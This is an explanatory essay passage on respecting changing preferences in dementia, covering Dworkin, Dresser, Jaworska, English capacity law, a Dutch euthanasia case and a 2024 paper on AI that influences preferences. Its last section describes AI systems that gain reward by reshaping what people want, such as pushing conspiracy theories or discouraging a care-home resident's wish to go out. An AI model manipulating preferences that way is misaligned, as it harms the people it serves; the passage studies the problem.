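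Carers who don't know β can try a range of values and see whether the decision changes, rather than assume a low value and risk clinging to their first impression. Take the carers who were 90% sure that a woman preferred tea, and then saw her choose coffee twice and tea once. Tea remains the better guess unless her β is above 2.2. If they are confident that it is between 0.5 and 2, they can keep bringing her tea. If it might be 3, three choices are too few to settle the question, and they should ask her again.

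A wrong guess about what someone wants does less harm if the step taken can be reversed. Suppose a man's family are 70% sure that he no longer wants his vegetable plot, and that if they are wrong, each week without it does him one unit of harm. If they give it up, the expected harm over the next year is 0.3 × 52 = 15.6 units. If they lend it to a neighbour for four weeks and then find out for certain whether he wants it back, the expected harm is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 units. The lower figure assumes that somebody checks. A healthy man would complain and get his plot back, but a man with apathy may say nothing, so his family need to set a date for asking him. Some steps are also harder to reverse than they look. A care home can move a resident back to her old room, but she may no longer recognise it.

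Waiting for a better time to ask can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. A preference that takes about 130 choices to detect when β is 0.5 takes 12 when β is 2. If a woman is alert one morning in three, asking her one question on each of those mornings takes about five weeks instead of more than four months.

The carer has to judge whether the person is having a good morning before hearing the answer, and decide in advance how often to ask. A woman who prefers tea but has a β of 0.5 asks for coffee 38% of the time. If a carer who would rather make coffee asks up to three times and stops as soon as she says "coffee", he will get that answer 76% of the time. If her decline is steady, there may be no better time to wait for, so her carers should ask her the most important questions first.

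## Which preferences count when the person has changed

A carer who asks the important questions early may get two reliable answers that conflict. Suppose a woman was a vegetarian on principle for forty years. She now has dementia, and at lunch she takes the sausages. Her carers have checked, as far as they can, that she knows what sausages are and that she picks them wherever they are on the table, even on her good days. She once valued a meal with meat at −10 and now values it at 3, and both figures are correct.

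The carers can't learn which figure to act on by watching her for longer, because neither figure is a mistake. To choose, they need another normative assumption, like those Armstrong and Mindermann proved an observer needs to separate values from errors.

Philosophers have mostly argued about a more serious version of this problem. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with dementia whom an acquaintance described as one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin asks readers to imagine that Margo, while she was well, had signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she then gets a curable illness.

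### The case for earlier wishes

Dworkin's first argument is about what is good for Margo. He separates *experiential interests*, which matter because of how they feel, from *critical interests*, which make a life go better or worse as a whole. Bae's *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* gives golf as an example of the first kind. People who don't enjoy golf are not making a mistake, and their lives are no worse as a result. Keeping one's independence might be a critical interest. Dworkin thinks that people with serious dementia can no longer form critical interests, so Margo has only those she formed when she was well. He gives these priority over her present pleasures. By the same reasoning, forty years of conviction would outweigh the pleasure of eating sausages.

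In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) begins his second argument by asking why anyone should respect a choice they think is bad. He considers two answers. On the first, the *evidentiary view*, we respect people's choices because they usually know their own interests best. This view gives little weight to the choices of someone with serious dementia. It also gives little weight to an advance directive, since people are poor judges of what they would want in circumstances they have never experienced.

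Dworkin rejects the evidentiary view because we also let people act against what they themselves think is good for them, as many smokers do. He prefers the *integrity view*, on which autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own convictions. A person does this when she plans for her own dementia, but can no longer do it once the dementia is serious. Dworkin concludes that her earlier decision keeps its authority, which he calls *precedent autonomy*. An observer that infers values from choices takes the evidentiary view, because it treats each choice as data and gives that data less weight as β falls. On the integrity view, a competent choice has authority even if it is poor evidence of what would be good for the person.

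To test precedent autonomy, Dworkin imagines a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions. If the man needs blood and pleads for it while thinking clearly, Dworkin would give it to him. If an accident has deranged the man when he pleads, and he would be appalled by the transfusion after recovering his mind, Dworkin would withhold it. Dworkin argues that the expected regret cannot explain the difference, because he would give blood to the clear-headed man even if he were confident that the man would regret it the next day.

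This comparison shows that losing capacity matters when the patient will recover, but it does not show what to do for a person with advanced dementia, who will not. Someone could consistently hold that a doctor may ignore a plea for life only if the patient has lost capacity *and* will regain it.

Dworkin accepts that his view has "austere consequences". If a woman competently refused life-prolonging care in advance and now begs for it, her right to autonomy requires doctors to withhold it. They may have other reasons to treat her, such as humanity, but treating her would violate her autonomy. He also limits precedent autonomy to people who made an actual decision about the circumstances they are now in. A relative's guess about what would fit her character doesn't count, and neither would a computer's prediction from her old emails. If the vegetarian never considered what she should eat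 if she developed dementia, precedent autonomy doesn't apply to her meals, and only the argument from critical interests remains.

### The case for the person who is here now

Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law, sides with the present patient. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that carers should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the most direct argument for this. A decision made today can affect only the present and the future, so it should best serve the patient's present and future interests. Margo enjoys her life, and treatment would let her continue to enjoy it.

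Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, adds that advance decisions have shortcomings and that society has moral and legal duties to protect people with disabilities. One shortcoming, which follows from Dworkin's own remark about circumstances people have never faced, is that the healthy Margo was guessing what dementia would be like. *Advance decisions in dementia* also defends the present patient, arguing that people with dementia keep some right to make their own choices because choosing gives them a sense of liberty.

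The best objection is that the healthy Margo may have correctly predicted what her life with dementia would be like. Asscher and van de Vathorst (2019), in *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002*, point out that many people who write such directives have already pictured themselves happily watching children's television and want to avoid exactly that. Telling them that they would enjoy it misses their point. A defender of Dresser can reply that the wish is still about how a life should look, while following it would deprive someone of a life she enjoys. This reply does not refute the objection. The two sides disagree about whether something a person no longer cares about can harm her.

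Some philosophers try to avoid the conflict by arguing that severe dementia replaces one person with another, and that the first has no right to bind the second. Dworkin thinks the person survives, but admits that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if that were false. The patient is also legally the same person. Asscher and van de Vathorst note that no advance directive could be valid if the patient were a different person from the one who signed it.

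### Values without the means to act on them

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepts much of Dworkin's framework but, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputes one premise in each of his arguments: that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests, and that they have lost the capacity for autonomy. Dworkin treats that capacity as a single ability, but Jaworska's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry divides it into the ability to value something and the ability to work out how to act on that value in a complicated world. Brain disease can destroy the second ability and leave the first intact.

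The entry gives the example of a woman who once prized independence above everything and did not want doctors to prolong her life if she developed Alzheimer's disease. She now has moderate Alzheimer's and no longer values independence, but she still values her family, although she is too confused to do much about it. Dworkin would give her present values authority only if she could still run her own life, so he holds that her earlier wishes govern. Jaworska holds that having values is enough, so the woman's present values govern and whoever decides for her should carry them out.

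Jaworska's view can also support the earlier conviction. Suppose the vegetarian still gets upset about cruelty to animals but no longer connects it with the meat on her plate. Her values haven't changed, and a helper who acted on them would bring her the lentils. If she no longer minds the cruelty at all, the sausages are probably just something she likes.

It is hard to tell valuing from liking. A reinforcer test can measure how hard a woman will work for a visit from her son, but not whether the visit matters to her in the way her independence once did. Dworkin's signs of autonomy are that a person's choices are fairly stable and fairly continuous with their earlier life. Carers could check for both, but requiring continuity would assume that almost any large change of values is a loss of autonomy, which is the point in dispute.

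Asscher and van de Vathorst report another objection, that dementia removes values without replacing them. The woman lost the ability to care about independence without ever deciding that it was unimportant. Jaworska can grant this, because she describes the remaining values as a reduced set of the old ones. The woman already loved her family before she had dementia, but now nothing outweighs that love.

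### Capacity for one decision at one time

Carers have to act even though philosophers disagree about which preferences count, so the law has to settle who decides. *Decision-making capacity* is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular choice at a particular time. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* presumes that an adult has this capacity unless someone shows that he more likely than not lacks it. A carer who thinks there is a 40% chance that he lacks capacity must therefore let him decide. Before treating him as unable to decide, a carer must also have taken every practicable step to help him decide.

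Sections 2 and 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* define the test. A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves him unable to do any one of four things at the time:

- understand the relevant information
- retain it, though a short time may be enough
- use or weigh it
- communicate a decision by any means

These abilities are part of the planner, so someone can fail the test with their values intact. Passing it does not depend on what the person chooses, since the Act forbids carers to infer incapacity merely from an unwise decision.

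Capacity in this sense can come and go. The husband with Lewy body dementia might have been able to decide about an operation in the morning, when he was clear, but not in the afternoon, when he was confused. Dworkin's test of competence, by contrast, is whether someone can still direct a whole life. He says it would be a mistake to call an occasionally lucid patient "periodically" autonomous.

Under the legal test, the preferences that count also change abruptly when a person loses capacity for a decision. The vegetarian may well understand enough to choose her own lunch. If so, she can have the sausages, and her forty years of conviction carry no legal weight. Her past wishes are considered only if she lacks capacity for that choice.

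### Best interests and best interpretation

Under the Act, whoever decides for a person without capacity must act in that person's *best interests*. Section 4 requires the carer to consider more than his own view of what is good for her. He must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything she wrote while she had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her. He must also consider whether and when she is likely to regain capacity, and must involve her as far as he reasonably can. These requirements include the evidence that Dworkin and Dresser each rely on, but section 4 gives no rule for weighing one against the other.

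*General comment No. 1* (2014), by the UN committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, says that states must not take away a person's right to decide because she fails a test of mental capacity. One reason it gives is that such tests presume to assess accurately "the inner-workings of the human mind". Whoever applies the test does have to infer the person's planner, the process that turns her preferences into choices, from her behaviour, and the same behaviour can fit more than one planner.

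The committee's alternative is *supported decision-making*. The person chooses someone she trusts to explain the options and help her communicate or deal with a bank, but the decision remains hers. She also decides when any advance directive takes effect, so it does not start automatically when a doctor finds that she lacks capacity. A supporter might remind the vegetarian of her old principles, explain what is in the sausages, and then help her get whichever meal she asks for.

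If nobody can find out what a person wants, even after a serious effort, the committee requires the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of a judgment about best interests. For example, a carer would choose the meal that the person's words, habits and history suggest she wants, even if another would be better for her.

That leaves open which of her words and which part of her history should count. *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’* (Skowron, 2019) describes how commentators distinguish "will" from "preferences". George Szmukler, for example, takes a person's will to be her deeply held and fairly stable values, as opposed to the preferences she currently expresses. On that reading, the disagreement between Dworkin and Dresser becomes a conflict between will and preferences. Another commentator doubts that claiming to know a person's true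 will better than she does justifies overruling her any more than appealing to her incapacity and best interests does.

Skowron argues that accuracy alone does not make an interpretation of someone's preferences the best one, because interpreting people changes what they want. In his example, a man doesn't know what he wants to eat. His friend mentions that they haven't had fish for a long time, and the man, who had no hidden wish for fish, decides it would be perfect. Such changes may be harmless, but a controlling carer might ask "are you really sure?" whenever a resident shows some independence and never when she gives in. Eventually she may no longer want to be independent. A record of her preferences would then be accurate even though the carer's pressure had changed them, so Skowron argues that carers must also respect the person's rights in how they reach an interpretation.

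This has practical consequences in the United Kingdom. European human rights law requires legal safeguards, including access to a court, when somebody is deprived of their liberty. From 2014, people usually understood this to cover anyone who lacked capacity to agree to her care, was under continuous supervision and was not free to leave, even if she seemed content. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled the 2014 decision behind that understanding. According to the court's *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), someone without legal capacity can still give "valid consent" if she has a basic awareness of her living arrangements and can communicate whether she is happy with them. Carers should not infer consent where there is serious doubt.

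The ruling gives legal force to the present feelings of people who would fail a capacity test, but it can also leave them with less protection. Three charities called it "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. Wells (2026), in *The Discipline of Reasons*, says the court arguably allowed a breach of the ancient right not to be detained except by law. The evidence from preference assessments is another reason for care, because a resident as polite as Dorothy might well tell a visitor that she was happy where she was even if she wasn't.

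### A Dutch directive and the patient it described

In 2016 a Dutch doctor had to decide whether to act on a patient's earlier wish to die. Dutch law allows a doctor to end a patient's life if, among other conditions, the patient has made a voluntary and well-considered request and is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. A written directive can replace a spoken request when the patient can no longer express her will.

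Asscher and van de Vathorst report that the patient learned in October 2012 that she had Alzheimer's disease and signed a directive soon afterwards. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home. In 2015 the patient updated the part about dementia, writing that she wanted euthanasia "when I think the time is right", that she did not want to live in a nursing home for people with dementia, and that she trusted she would receive euthanasia "at my request" once her quality of life was low enough.

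This can mean that she wanted to die once she needed a nursing home, or that she wanted to decide for herself when to die, which she could no longer do when the question arose.

In January 2016 her family doctor judged that she could no longer decide about euthanasia, and she moved into a nursing home. The verdict describes her as fearful, sad and angry. She roamed the corridors day and night and hammered on doors until her hands hurt. She said up to twenty times a day that she wished to die. Medication did not relieve her distress. Two independent physicians agreed that the case met the legal conditions.

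In April the nursing-home doctor put a sedative in the patient's morning coffee without telling her, and then began the euthanasia. The patient sat up, and her family restrained her while the doctor finished. One movement by a sedated woman cannot show whether she was resisting death, resisting a needle, or reacting without understanding anything.

The regional committees that review euthanasia cases found that the doctor had not met the conditions. They thought the directive was ambiguous and that the doctor should have taken possible resistance seriously. The disciplinary court also found the directive too unclear, and held that the doctor should have tried to discuss the plan with the patient. It said a consistent wish to die at the time could have supported the request, even if the patient lacked capacity. The criminal court acquitted the doctor in 2019. It read the directive together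 with what the patient had told her doctors and family, and found it clear. It saw no point in requiring the patient to confirm a wish to die when she could not understand death or euthanasia. On that view, her daily statements could be evidence of suffering but not a request.

In April 2020 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) upheld the criminal court's decision. It also annulled the disciplinary penalty, as DutchNews.nl's *Supreme Court clears euthanasia doctor of murdering severe dementia patient* (2020) reported. The court held that a doctor may follow a written request for euthanasia from a patient with advanced dementia if the request specifically covers that situation and the patient is suffering unbearably. The doctor may interpret the request using other evidence of what the patient meant. The patient's later words or behaviour can block the request if they show that her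 condition is not the one she had described. Because such a patient may behave unpredictably, a doctor may have reason to sedate her beforehand.

The court therefore gave earlier wishes less authority than Dworkin's argument would. As Asscher and van de Vathorst explain, Dutch law allows euthanasia in such cases only when the patient's earlier wish and present interests both support it, so a doctor could not lawfully perform it on someone as happy as Margo. They think the directive should morally prevail even then. Many Dutch doctors would refuse, and 220 of them had placed newspaper advertisements saying they would never perform euthanasia on a patient who was unaware of it.

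### When the helper can change what a person wants

So far, illness has caused the change in preferences, but a helper can also cause it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems that can change preferences in this way. It models a person as having a set of reward functions, R_θ, where θ covers everything that affects how she judges things, including her beliefs and emotions. Each action by the system can change both the world and θ. The paper assumes that the system already knows all the reward functions and how they change, so any remaining difficulty does not come from faulty inference.

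They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person might have. In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob now rates this at −100, but seeing them would turn him into someone who rates it at 100. A system that adds up how Bob feels at each moment maximises

Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1),

where θt is Bob's state of mind at time t, a_t is the system's action, and s_t and s_t+1 are the situations before and after it. Three showings give −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system converts him.

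Most people would object to this. But the same numbers could also fit a man who dreads his first session of water therapy and loves it from then on, and most people would approve of a carer persuading him to try it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not identify the right objective.

A care home could create the same incentive without anyone intending harm. Suppose a resident wants to go out every afternoon, but the staff can take her only one day in five. She rates that day at 5 and each of the others at −2, an average of −0.6. An AI companion could spend ten days discouraging her, which she rates at −4 a day, until she is content to watch television. She then rates each day at 1. After 32 days her total is −18, compared with −19.2 if the companion had left her wishes alone, and the gap keeps growing. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version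 of this result for a person with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the best long-run average after the change is higher than the best without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

An observer who visited on day 33 would correctly infer that she likes television. She might even count as consenting to stay indoors, although a British court would also consider how her carers imposed the restrictions.

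Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing among a person's reward functions, and find a cost in each.

| Rule | Whose judgment counts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person at each moment | rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | the person at the end | gives even freer rein to change her |
| Initial reward | the person at the start | can lock in old wishes and make her later self miserable |
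| Natural shifts | the person as she would have become without the system | gives up on helping her improve on that, and may still change her |
| Constrained real-time | the person at each moment, with no effect allowed on how her preferences develop | often permits almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | the person now, ignoring the future | makes the system less capable, and some influence pays off at once |
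| Privileged reward | one chosen version of her | somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | every version of her | may permit only doing nothing |

They argue that recommender systems trained on clicks in effect use the first rule, and that the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles the second.

A system that serves a person's starting preferences can also change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He then hates the life, rating it at −10 at every step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his original self would have wanted it to.

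Carroll and colleagues do not discuss dementia, but some of their rules resemble the philosophers' positions. Dresser's concern for the patient as she is now is close to real-time reward. Dworkin's view gives priority to the last reward function she held while competent. "Natural shifts" is less of a compromise than it looks, because in dementia the natural course is the disease. A companion that helped a woman hold on to her old interests would be judged by the preferences she would have had if she had lost those interests.

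The last rule, ParetoUD, comes closest to the Dutch requirement that earlier and present interests agree. The system may act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one for which no other passing policy would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

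Applying this rule to Margo requires two further decisions. Carroll and colleagues count only reward functions that a person could still come to have, which would exclude the healthy Margo from any decision made after her illness. If the designers include her anyway, they must also decide what counts as doing nothing. If it means giving no antibiotics, the healthy Margo vetoes treatment and Margo dies. If it means following the hospital's usual practice of treating curable infections, the present Margo vetoes any departure from it and she lives.
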